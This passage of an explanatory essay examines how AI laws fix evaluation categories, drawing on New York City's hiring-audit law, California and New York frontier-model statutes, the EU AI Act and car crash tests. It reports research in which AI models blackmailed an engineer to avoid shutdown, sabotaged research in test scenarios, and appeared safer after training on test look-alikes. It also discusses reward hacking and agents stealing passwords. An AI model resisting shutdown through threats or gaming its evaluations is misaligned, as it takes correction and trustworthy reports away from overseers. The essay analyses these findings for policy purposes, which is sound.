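# Writing AI evaluation categories into law: what fixed lists catch, what they miss and how they can adapt

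## What does it mean to write evaluation categories into law?

Some laws on artificial intelligence list things that a company must test or assess. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers who use an algorithm to screen job applicants to first have an independent auditor compare how the tool treats men and women, and people of different races and ethnicities. The law does not mention age, so the auditor does not have to check for age discrimination. An audit could find little disparity in a tool that rejected every applicant over fifty, as long as it rejected men and women, and members of each racial group, at about the same rate. Rejecting people for their age is still illegal under older discrimination laws, and a rejected applicant can sue.

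Sex and race are evaluation categories in this law. An evaluation category is a group, capability, hazard or use that a law names as something to test or assess. Legislators have drawn up similar lists for the catastrophic dangers of the most capable AI models, and for sensitive uses of AI in areas such as hiring. When a law names categories, an inspector can check whether a company did the test, and anyone can compare two companies' results. But the list may become outdated, or companies may work through it and put little effort into failures that nobody thought to name. How serious these problems are depends on details such as which parts of the test the legislature fixed and who may change them later.

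### Evaluations and their categories

An evaluation is a structured test or assessment of what an AI system can do, tends to do or does to the people it affects. Convergence Analysis (2024), a research group that surveyed AI regulation, described an early example by METR, a non-profit that designs such tests. METR gave twelve tasks to four agents that ran on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, to test whether they could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. All four agents found a password stored in a file system, but none completed the harder task of stealing a student's login with a fake website and an email. Convergence Analysis found no major law at the time that used tests of this kind.

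The New York audit is also an evaluation, even though the auditor sets the hiring tool no tasks and mostly counts which applicants got through. When a law names groups of people, evaluators compare outcomes between the groups, usually using records of real decisions, so they need to know who belongs to which group. If the law instead names a capability or a hazard, such as help with making a biological weapon, they examine the model itself, often before its public release.

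The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including hiring, and systems for these uses must meet strict requirements before anyone sells or uses them. The list mainly determines who has to carry out an assessment, and much less what the assessor looks at.

One language model could come under all these laws at once. New York City's law would apply because an employer uses the model to score applicants, California's because of the computing power used to train it, and the EU's because hiring is a high-risk use. The examinations would barely overlap, since an audit that compares selection rates for men and women doesn't assess risks from biological weapons.

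### Four things a law can fix

A law on testing can specify which systems it covers, which categories someone must examine, what measure they use and which result counts as failure. Legislators rarely specify all four. New York's city council defined the automated employment decision tools its law covers and identified the groups to examine. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, set the measure later. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to calculate an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. In one of the department's worked examples, a tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, so the women's ratio is 0.979. Neither the council nor the department has set a failing result, and the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms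 that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit shows.

Each of the four can go out of date while the other three stay sound. Coverage is the clearest example. Laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, usually identify them by the amount of computation used in training. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think tank's comparison of such laws, cites a May 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI, which found three models above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California and New York, and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true numbers may well be higher, because Epoch can count only models whose training computation it can estimate. If developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation, dangerous models will fall below the threshold even though the list of dangers is still right. Governor Gavin Newsom made a version of this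 argument in 2024 when he vetoed S.B. 1047, an earlier California bill, saying that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the big ones. S.B. 53, which California passed the next year, provides for an annual review of its definitions of "frontier model" and "developer", according to the law firm ZwillGen.

New York City's groups can shift because of federal decisions. The council borrowed them from the EEO-1, a form on which larger employers report the sex, race and ethnicity of their staff to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Morgan Lewis' *EEOC Proposes Rescinding Employer Data Reporting Requirements* (2026) reports that the commission added a "Middle Eastern or North African" option in 2024 and withdrew the option of reporting non-binary employees in 2025. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) voted to propose abolishing the form, though employers had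 to keep filing in the meantime, as the law firm Proskauer noted in *EEOC Moves to End Demographic Reporting* (2026). A federal agency can therefore unsettle the city's categories without a vote in New York, and without any change in how good a measure the impact ratio is.

A measure may need revision even when the category it measures stays the same. Between its first draft rule in September 2022 and its second in December, the city's department revised the calculation for tools that give applicants a score but did not change the groups. Capability tests usually need revision because models improve. METR's twelve tasks were informative because the agents of the day could do some but not others. Once every agent can do all twelve, the tasks no longer distinguish a worrying model from an ordinary one, even though the underlying hazard is just as real.

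Suppose a law written in 2023 had defined the failing result as finding unknown flaws in widely used software, and had barred any model that could do so on its own. At the time, such a model would have been a dangerous exception. CSIS recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of such flaws across the major operating systems. As other developers catch up, the same rule could bar every leading model, and the legislature would have to choose between enforcing it and changing it.

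### What happens to everything off the list

Under Local Law 144, an audit "shall include but not be limited to" a test on the borrowed groups. An auditor may also test for age but doesn't have to. As far as duties go, then, the city has a closed list, meaning one that creates no duty for anything it doesn't name.

A legislature can add to a closed list a residual duty, which is a duty to look for and assess serious risks that the list does not name. For example, a city might tell auditors to check sex and race, and then to report any other group that the tool seems to treat badly. Without such a duty, there can be a coverage gap, a serious failure that no required evaluation category covers. It is hard to determine how much looking is enough to meet a residual duty. An auditor who compares three more groups and finds nothing may have searched adequately, or may have chosen groups that were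 unlikely to reveal a problem.

Lawyers know this problem as the choice between rules and standards. A rule settles in advance what people must do: calculate this ratio, for these groups, once a year. A standard states an aim, such as reasonable care, and leaves its application to later judgment, typically by a court or a regulator. The opening findings of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a state law on frontier models, contain language of this second sort. They speak of developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Nobody can leave a hazard off a standard, since it has no list to begin with, but a developer may find out only afterwards that its care fell short. (Engineers use the word differently. A *technical* standard is a detailed specification, and often contains a good many rules.)

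### Where the list sits, and who can change it

A list in the statute itself is the hardest to change, because only the legislature can do it. California's S.B. 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025 and became law on 29 September, according to the legislative tracker Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). That took under nine months, but its sponsor had already lost a year to S.B. 1047, which was vetoed. New York's RAISE Act took longer. It passed in June 2025, the governor signed it in December and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Adding a category to a statute will probably take a year or more, and although these two bills became law, there is a fair chance that an attempt will fail.

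An annex is a list attached to a statute. It is as binding as the rest of the statute, but the legislature can let someone else amend it. Delegated power is the authority a legislature gives an agency or commission to change part of a law without passing a new one. The European Commission has this power over the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Once the Commission decides on a change, the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, have three months to object, or six if they extend the period. This is in addition to the time the Commission takes to decide.

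Agencies write regulations, and New York City's audit rule shows how long that can take. The city's department published a first draft on 23 September 2022, held two public hearings, adopted a final text in April 2023 and began enforcing it on 5 July, a little over nine months after the first draft. It could reopen the rule in the same way, but shows no sign of planning to. Its *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) includes plans to add or change rules on hidden fees, subscriptions, funeral prices and tax preparers in the same chapter of the city's rules, but nothing on hiring tools.

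The final RAISE Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A legislature can also delegate only part of a definition. Under the version of S.B. 1047 described in a California State Assembly analysis, *SB 1047*, a new state division would have set the computing threshold from 2027, but the statute would have kept a minimum training cost of $100 million. However low the division set the computing threshold, the law would not have covered a new model that cost less than $100 million to train.

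Technical standards and codes of practice sit below regulations. Experts and companies draft them together, often at a regulator's invitation. CSIS notes that the EU AI Act sets only broad duties for developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted from autumn 2024 to July 2025, supplies the detail. The last layer is company policy. A developer can rewrite its own safety framework whenever it chooses, and most of the laws CSIS compared require a review about once a year. Rewriting the framework is the quickest way to add a new hazard, but it leaves the choice of hazard to the company whose model is being evaluated.

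### Ordering a test, or ordering a document

A law can name a danger without requiring any particular test for it, and many American frontier AI laws do this. The California Legislature's analysis of S.B. 53, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists the main duties of large developers: publish a safety framework, publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) records that legislators had hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in mind, but its title accurately describes S.B. 53 as a disclosure law. In the RAISE Act, the section after the definitions is headed "Transparency requirements".

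Suppose two developers must each publish how they assess the risk that their model helps someone make a biological weapon. One pays biologists to work with the model for a month, and the other runs a multiple-choice quiz. Both have described an assessment, and both may well have complied. California can penalise a developer that departs from its own published framework, but nobody can compare the two results as they could compare two impact ratios.

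CSIS cites the 2025 AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. The figure is from before these state laws took effect, when testing was the companies' choice, and firms may have done more testing than they reported.

Legislators have tried to go further, mostly by requiring outside evaluators. Drafts of both S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act contained such a duty at some point, but the final versions require developers only to disclose whether they used one. Illinois lawmakers kept the duty in their own bill, S.B. 315. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but they may do it internally, and the Act does not specify the tests. An order to evaluate can therefore leave nearly everything open. New York City's law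 is about as specific as such an order gets, and even sets the formula, but it requires an employer with a terrible ratio only to publish it.

Side by side, and without their details, the three main examples look like this:

| | New York City hiring audits | Frontier laws in California and New York | EU AI Act annexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of category | Groups of people | Hazards of a model | Uses |
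| What brings a system in | Use in hiring or promotion | Computation in training | A use on the list |
| Where the list sits | Statute, borrowing from a federal form | Statute | Annex |
| Who can change the list | City council; indirectly, a federal agency | State legislature | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| Who chooses the measure | City agency | Developer | Largely technical standards bodies |
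| What counts as failure | Nothing | Developer's own thresholds | Not meeting the Act's requirements |
| What the law orders | A test with published results | A published account of how the developer assesses risk | An assessment before sale or use |
| Anything off the list | No duty to test | No duty to assess | No high-risk duties |

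## Why would a fixed list of tests miss failures?

New York City's list omits age, a gap that is easy to describe and, with enough votes, easy to fix. Listing a failure that nobody has seen yet is much harder. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic reported that models from across the industry would sometimes blackmail an engineer who was about to shut them down, in fictional scenarios that researchers had designed to elicit misbehavior (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). A legislator drafting a list of AI dangers in 2020 would have had little reason to include blackmail by the software itself.

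The number of possible failures also grows quickly once a model can use tools. Suppose an AI agent can read email and make payments. It may pass a separate test of each ability and still pay a thief who emails it a fake invoice. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, count at least one thing to check for each tool, and one more for each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, ten tools give 10 + 45 = 55 things to check, and twenty tools give 20 + 190 = 210. An evaluator who runs three checks per tool covers 30 of the 55 things to check for ten tools, or 55%. For twenty tools, the evaluator runs twice as many checks but covers only 60 of the 210, or 29%.

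The calculation assumes that every check has a minimum cost and covers only one thing. A single realistic exercise, such as having the agent run a mock office for a day, would test many pairs at once, so coverage need not fall that steeply. But a statute that names capabilities one by one probably pushes evaluators towards separate checks instead.

### When the technology changes under the same words

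A category can stay on the list while the thing it refers to changes. Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models to avoid harm almost entirely on chat conversations in which the model had no tools. According to Kutasov and colleagues, this was enough while people mostly used the models for chat, but not once the models began to act on their own with tools. The researchers now think this gap in the training largely explains the blackmail. Suppose a 2023 law had required developers to test for harmful behaviour, and they had complied by testing chat conversations. Two years later the law's wording would have been the same, but the same tests would have covered less of what the models did.

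Cars went through a slower version of this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American car insurers fund, began rating cars in 1995. In its first test, 40% of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 mph, with a dummy in the driver's seat. At the time, the main danger was that the front of the passenger compartment would crumple, and people in the back were substantially less likely to die than people in the front. Manufacturers then built stronger compartments and put airbags and better seat belts in the front. In cars from model year 2007 onward, a belted person in the back has a 46% higher risk of fatal injury than a belted person in the front, according to IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022).

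The front became so much safer that this could happen without the back seat becoming more dangerous. A test with one dummy at the wheel went from covering one of the riskier seats in the car to covering one of the safer ones.

### Categories that are too coarse

Suppose a hiring tool selects 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 1.0, meaning the tool selects them at the same rate as men. But suppose 20 of the women once took a career break, and the tool selects 5 of those 20 (25%) and 45 of the other 80 (56%). The audit has a category for women, but its figure for the whole group doesn't show that the tool selects women who took a break less than half as often as the other women.

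"Frontal crash" was also a coarse category. Most models had been earning good ratings in the 40% test for years when IIHS introduced a second version in 2012. In the new test, only 25% of the car's front hits the barrier, as when a car clips a tree or a pole, and the impact bypasses most of the structure that protects the people inside. At first most models earned marginal or poor ratings, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). Both tests are frontal crashes at the same speed, so either would have satisfied a law that required "a frontal crash test".

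An AI model's test results can depend on small details of the scenario. One of Anthropic's scenarios gives the model an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A statute that required a sabotage test would be unlikely to specify the name, so two honest evaluators could choose different names and report quite different rates of misbehavior for the same model.

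### Effort follows the reward

Besides being incomplete or out of date, a fixed list can change how companies behave, and under some conditions this makes things worse in the areas the list doesn't cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out these conditions in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The scores measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and critics of such pay feared that teachers would drill the basics and neglect the rest.

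In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, adding effort to each until the reward for a little more no longer covers its cost. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, perhaps because both need the same people in the same week. They are complements if effort on one lowers the marginal cost of effort on the other. The result depends on the sign of C₁₂, the change in the marginal cost of task 1 as effort on task 2 rises, which is positive for substitutes and negative for complements.

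Take an AI developer that puts effort *x* into the tests a law lists and effort *y* into looking for other problems. Penalties and publicity make each unit of *x* worth an amount *a* to the developer. Each unit of *y* is worth 6, because the developer cares about its reputation and fears lawsuits. Let the total cost of effort be ½*x*² + ½*y*² + ½*xy*, where the last term makes the tasks compete. The developer does best when

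*a* = *x* + ½*y*  and  6 = *y* + ½*x*.

If *a* is 6, the solution is *x* = 4 and *y* = 4. If the legislature then raises the penalties until *a* is 9, the developer doubles its effort on the listed tests to 8 and halves its effort on everything else to 2. When *a* reaches 12, it works only on the listed tests. A unit of other work is worth 6 throughout, but it becomes harder to do because the listed tests take up the people who would have done it.

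If the last term of the cost is −½*xy* instead, so that work on one task makes the other easier, the result reverses. Raising *a* from 6 to 9 now raises the effort on unlisted problems as well, from 12 to 14. Without an *xy* term, the unlisted effort stays at 6 whatever the value of *a*.

| Value of a unit of listed effort (*a*) | Tasks compete: listed / unlisted effort | No interaction: listed / unlisted effort | Tasks help each other: listed / unlisted effort |
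|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 / 4 | 6 / 6 | 12 / 12 |
| 9 | 8 / 2 | 9 / 6 | 16 / 14 |
| 12 | 12 / 0 | 12 / 6 | 20 / 16 |

(The numbers are comparable down a column but not across the table, since the costs differ.)

The stronger reward may be worthwhile even when the tasks compete. Going from 6 to 9 raised listed effort by four units and reduced unlisted effort by two, so the public loses only if a unit of unlisted effort is worth more than twice as much as a unit of listed effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, apart from an adjustment for risk, the best reward for the measured task is B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂, where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The fraction is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces, which is one half in the example. If the displaced effort is valuable enough, the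 best reward is zero or negative, and the employer should pay a flat wage.

In the last two weeks before an AI release, required tests probably compete with the search for new failures, because the same few specialists can either run the required biology tests or look for something new. Over a longer period, the two tasks may help each other. An auditor who has gathered and cleaned an employer's hiring records to compare men with women has already done much of the work of comparing older applicants with younger ones, if the records include ages.

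Wang and Huang apply the multitask model to AI systems, treating the system in training as the worker and its evaluators as the employer. They prove that any system that responds to its evaluation will put too little effort into qualities that the evaluation leaves out, and they call this inevitable. But they assume that total effort is fixed and that each quality depends only on the effort put into it. Under these assumptions tasks can only compete, so the proof doesn't cover the case in which tasks help each other and the result reverses.

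The size of the reward also matters. New York City's audit has no failing result, so it gives employers little reason to shift their effort. Companies would probably shift more effort under the EU AI Act, because they may not sell a high-risk system that falls short of its requirements. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest a remedy that doesn't change the reward: giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could do this by assigning the open-ended search to a team that doesn't work on the required tests.

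### The passenger's side of the car

IIHS ran its 25% test only on the driver's side, since every car has a driver and many carry no passenger. By 2016, thirteen manufacturers had responded by changing the structure of 97 vehicles, nearly three quarters of which then earned a good rating. IIHS then crashed seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings on the passenger side, at the same speed, to see whether passengers had benefited too.

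Only one of the seven, the Hyundai Tucson, did well enough for a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door opened. In the Nissan Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. When engineers removed the bumper covers, they could see differences between the two sides of both cars. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but still did substantially worse on the passenger's side.

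Some of the difference between the driver's and passenger's sides has nothing to do with incentives. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's side of any car, and for the Tucson and the Honda CR-V the differences were small enough to be ordinary variation between tests. But IIHS also ran the older 40% test on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did well. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the study, pointed out that countries that drive on the left run the 40% test on that side, whereas only IIHS ran the 25% test at all. Two cars are a small sample, but the RAV4 did poorly on the passenger's side in the 25% test, which nobody had routinely run on that side.

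The results do not show that passengers became less safe, because IIHS did not compare the cars with older versions of the same models. Manufacturers may have strengthened the driver's side and left the passenger's side as it was, which would fit the middle column of the table better than the left-hand one. David Zuby, the institute's chief research officer, said that IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly.

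In 2017 IIHS also began rating the passenger's side. Ten of the first thirteen midsize cars earned a good rating, and none had the weak structure of the worst SUVs. The midsize cars were newer and a different type of vehicle, so the two sets of results are not a direct before-and-after comparison, but Mueller thought some manufacturers had clearly been paying attention.

IIHS has no legal power, and Toyota could keep selling the RAV4 whatever its rating. If manufacturers follow a rating that closely when only publicity and sales are at stake, they would probably follow a legal test backed by fines at least as closely. The analogy between cars and AI models is weaker, because a manufacturer can reinforce one side of a car and leave the other alone, whereas all of an AI model's behaviour comes from the same network. An improvement on one test might therefore spread to everything else.

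### Training a model on its own test

To study how far improvement spreads, Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The average rate was 22%. They then generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation, which lowered the rate to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much of this material.

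Training on scenarios like the test made the problem look nearly solved on that test, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The researchers call such training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

They also tried a less direct approach, using a second dataset in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so the model itself is never the one tempted. This dataset was about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of look-alike scenarios, but it produced the same improvement on the test. The model trained on it also had the best overall score for misbehaviour on an older version of the audit.

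Training on look-alikes thus resembles the middle column of the table, where the test score improves but little changes elsewhere. Training on advice resembles the right-hand column. Whether improvement on one task carries over to others depends partly on how a developer raises its score. A law based only on the score gives the developer no reason to choose the method that also works elsewhere.

Anthropic was studying its own older models, using audits it had designed and with no regulator involved, and it wanted to know whether the improvement was real. A developer that faces a fine for failing a published test has more reason to train on that test and less reason to run a second audit, so the effect could well be stronger under a statute. But the researchers consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as a particular trick for getting past a model's safeguards. A legislature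 that bans one specific behaviour and cares about nothing beyond it loses little when developers train on the test.

### Goodhart's law

People often sum this up as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording is from Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern. According to the trade publication Central Banking, the economist Charles Goodhart originally wrote in 1975, while an adviser at the Bank of England, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes.

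The multitask model and Goodhart's law describe different problems. The crash tests fit the multitask model, because the driver's side did become safer and the problem was elsewhere in the car. Goodhart's law applies when the score on a listed item is no longer a good measure of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide basic skills test so that their scores would improve her performance rating.

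After 2007, EU standards and national taxes began to reward cars with low fuel consumption in laboratory tests. The gap between the laboratory figures and consumption on the road then grew from about 5% to more than 40% by 2014. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, simulated the effect on car buyers and found that buyers gained on balance over a wide range of assumptions, because manufacturers passed on the money they saved by gaming the test. The loss fell on the climate, which the rules existed to protect. Buyers who gain have little reason to complain, so a regulator that waits for complaints may never hear of the problem.

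Selecting by an imperfect measure can still improve results, despite Goodhart's law. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), will probably still get a better team than one who drafts at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat a score as the true goal plus an error and ask what happens to the goal as the score rises without limit. If both goal and error follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the goal keeps rising too, a case they call benign, although the very highest scores become less and less useful for identifying the best candidate. They also construct a case in which the error is occasionally enormous and tends to be largest where the goal is low. In that case, pushing up the score drives the goal down to its minimum. A regulator would therefore want to know whether the best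 scores on its test come from real quality or from some way of inflating the score, which it cannot tell from the score alone.

### What people take a pass to mean

In 2022 IIHS added a second dummy, in the back seat, to its original crash test. It ran the new version on 15 small SUVs that had all been rated good in the old one, and rated two good, one acceptable, three marginal and nine poor. It has since adjusted the criteria, and the acceptable one, the RAV4, is now marginal. The old ratings could not have helped a parent choose the safest car for a child in the back seat, because all 15 cars had the same one.

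The old test had worked. All 15 passenger compartments held up well, and IIHS reports that drivers of most vehicles are nearly 50% less likely to die in a frontal crash than they were 25 years earlier. But few people who buy a car with a good safety rating ask which seat the dummy was in. An employer whose hiring tool has passed a bias audit may likewise stop worrying about older applicants, even if the audit didn't cover age. An accurate audit would then leave those applicants worse off than no audit.

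A fixed list of tests can also miss failures when a company trains its model on scenarios like those in the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both have blackmail rates at or near zero in Anthropic's tests. Sonnet 4.5 reached that rate through training on scenarios like the test, and Kutasov and colleagues find that it misbehaves much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training. The two models would look equal in a table of test results. The researchers also say that Opus 4.5's score of 0% does not guarantee that it is safe in all situations.

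### How many gaps are open at once?

Legislators can add a missing category once they know about it, so part of the problem is delay. Little's law, a formula from the study of queues, gives a rough idea of the effect of that delay. In this formula, the average number of items in a system equals the average rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays. If 100 customers an hour enter a supermarket and each stays half an hour, there are on average 50 in the shop.

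Here the items are coverage gaps. A gap opens when a new kind of failure begins to occur, and closes when somebody adds a category for it. If gaps appear at a rate of *r* a year and each stays open for *T* years, then on average *r* × *T* of them are open. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, shows that the formula is exact over any finite period and that items need not arrive at a steady rate, so it would still hold if each major model release brought a burst of new failures.

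Suppose two gaps appear each year. Someone typically takes two years to notice and document a gap, and the legislature takes another year and a half to add it to the statute. *T*, the time a gap stays open, is then 3.5 years, and on average seven gaps are open. If the legislature hands the list to an agency that can change it in nine months, *T* falls to 2.75 years and the average to 5.5. If the legislature keeps the slow procedure but someone notices and documents gaps in half the time, *T* is 2.5 years and the average is five. With these invented numbers, finding gaps sooner reduces the average more than speeding up amendments does.

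The crash tests suggest that noticing a gap can take longer than acting on it. IIHS started the driver-side test in 2012, published the passenger-side results in June 2016 and was rating the passenger's side by October 2017. It therefore took about four years to produce the evidence and sixteen months to act on it. The back seat took longer. The fatality figures cover cars from model year 2007 onward, and IIHS added the second dummy in 2022. Manufacturers responded once back-seat protection counted towards the institute's awards. Early in the 2026 award season IIHS had 63 winners, up from 48 at the same point a year before, although the rules for the back seat had become stricter. But IIHS can add a test without the votes and objection periods that slow changes to a law.

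A few neglected gaps can account for most of the average number open at a time. Suppose 20 gaps appear over ten years, and legislators close 18 of them after a year each. The other two open at the start and stay open throughout. The 18 are open for a total of 18 years and the other two for 20, so the average number open is 38 ÷ 10 = 3.8, and more than half of that comes from the two that stayed open.

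The formula describes a past period exactly, but nobody knows *r* for AI in advance. Its value depends on what counts as one kind of failure. Someone who treats discrimination against older applicants and against disabled applicants as two gaps will get a higher *r* than someone who treats them as one. The formula also leaves out categories that are no longer useful but still cost money to test. IIHS drops such tests, and ended its roof-strength rating in 2022.

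The largest omission from *r* × *T* is severity. A gap that lets a hiring tool mark down a few applicants counts as much as one that lets a model help with a biological weapon. Severity probably affects *T* as well, since a failure that kills people gets attention quickly, while one that harms many people slightly may go unnoticed for years. A legislature that closed one catastrophic gap within three months but left six minor ones open for a decade would do badly on *r* × *T*, even though its priorities might have been right.

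## What do New York City's hiring audits measure, and what do they leave out?

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023, so there is now evidence of how a fixed list of groups works in practice. Researchers have collected more than a hundred audits, interviewed auditors and searched employers' websites for audits that the law may require them to post. They found many problems, but many of them have little to do with which groups are on the list.

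### Which tools need an audit

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation about job applicants or employees up for promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The statute doesn't define that phrase, but under the city's later rules, a tool meets the test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

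An employer who bases 40% of a hiring decision on a tool's score, 35% on an interview and 25% on references needs an audit, because the score is the heaviest factor. If the employer moves ten points from the score to the interview, the law no longer requires an audit, even though the software is the same and may treat applicants just as badly.

The law also covers a tool only if a computer chose at least some of its inputs or their weights. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Work* that this excludes a formula whose weights were set by hand, even if the people who set them meant to discriminate. And only someone who has applied for a specific job counts as a candidate, so an employer doesn't need an audit to use AI to search a résumé database and choose whom to invite to apply.

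If the law covers a tool, the employer can use it only if it has been audited within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice before using it. The law places no duty on the vendor that built the tool, though the vendor may arrange the audit. The city doesn't license or approve auditors, but they must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool, and they can't work for the companies involved or have a financial interest in them.

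### What the auditor calculates

The city's worked examples use two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups, taken from the federal EEO-1 form. The rules require an impact ratio for each group and for every combination of sex with race or ethnicity, which makes 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 ratios.

Figures for combinations of sex and race can reveal disparities that the separate figures don't show. Suppose a tool selects 60 white men, 40 white women, 40 Black men and 60 Black women, from 100 applicants in each group. It selects men and women at the same 50% rate, and likewise white and Black applicants, so the ratios for sex and for race are all 1.0. But it selects Black men at two thirds the rate of white men.

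The council and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection divided the work like this:

| | Statute | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | Those that "substantially assist or replace" judgment | What that phrase means |
| Frequency | An audit within the past year | The same |
| Groups | Sex, race and ethnicity, as on the federal form | Combinations of these |
| Measure | "Disparate impact", with no formula | Impact ratio, for selections and for scores |
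| Small groups | Nothing | Auditor may omit the ratio for a group under 2% of the data |
| Publication | A summary of the results | What the summary must contain |
| Penalty | Up to $500 for a first violation, $500 to $1,500 for later ones | No change to these limits |
| Pass mark | None | None |

The department could therefore widen the definition of a covered tool, or change the formula, without a council vote. The department added the combinations, which the statute doesn't mention. It is less clear whether it could add age in the same way.

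The 2% exclusion can remove the lowest ratio in one of the city's own examples. A résumé screener handles 2,571 applicants and selects 7 of the 17 Native American women, or 41.2%, compared with 52.2% of white men, which gives a ratio of 0.789. Because the 17 women are less than 1% of the applicants, the auditor may leave the ratio out, as long as the summary gives the group's numbers and a reason. The exclusion has some justification, because selecting one more of the 17 would have raised the ratio to 0.90, and a ratio that changes so much with one applicant is weak evidence about the tool.

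Under this exclusion, a tool could treat a small group badly for years without anyone publishing an impact ratio for that group. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found that the early audit reports left out 20% of impact ratios for this reason, and most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous groups.

### Ratios for scores

Many tools give each applicant a score and let the employer choose the cut-off. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides each share by the largest share.

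If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the women's impact ratio is 1.0. But suppose the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men. Then 4% of the women and 16% of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.25. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) call the median unrealistic because employers set their own thresholds. They recommend reporting disparities at every point in the score range.

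Pooling data from several employers can also hide a disparity. Employers that use the same tool may share one audit, provided each has contributed data or is new to the tool. Suppose a large employer selects 50% of its 900 male applicants and 50% of its 900 female applicants, while a small employer selects 50 of 100 men but only 20 of 100 women. The pooled rates are 50% for men and 47% for women, so both employers can publish a ratio of 0.94, although the small employer's own ratio is 0.40. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data had gone into the audit on its website.

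### The four-fifths guideline

The city set no pass mark, so people use the threshold in a federal guideline. Under that guideline, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (an impact ratio below 0.8) as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. The EEOC calls this threshold "merely a rule of thumb". An employer may have a lawful explanation for a ratio of 0.75, and can still lose a discrimination case with a ratio of 0.85.

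The four-fifths guideline still influences audits. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other people working with the law between July 2023 and January 2024. Nine of them described the guideline as a flawed target they had to address because their clients cared about it.

### A tool that rejects older applicants

Age is the simplest example of what the audit leaves out. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and 40% of each group are over 40. The tool selects 60% of the younger applicants and 20% of the older ones.

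| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Must the auditor calculate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 220 | 44% | 1.0 | Yes |
| Women | 500 | 220 | 44% | 1.0 | Yes |
| 40 and under | 600 | 360 | 60% | 1.0 | No |
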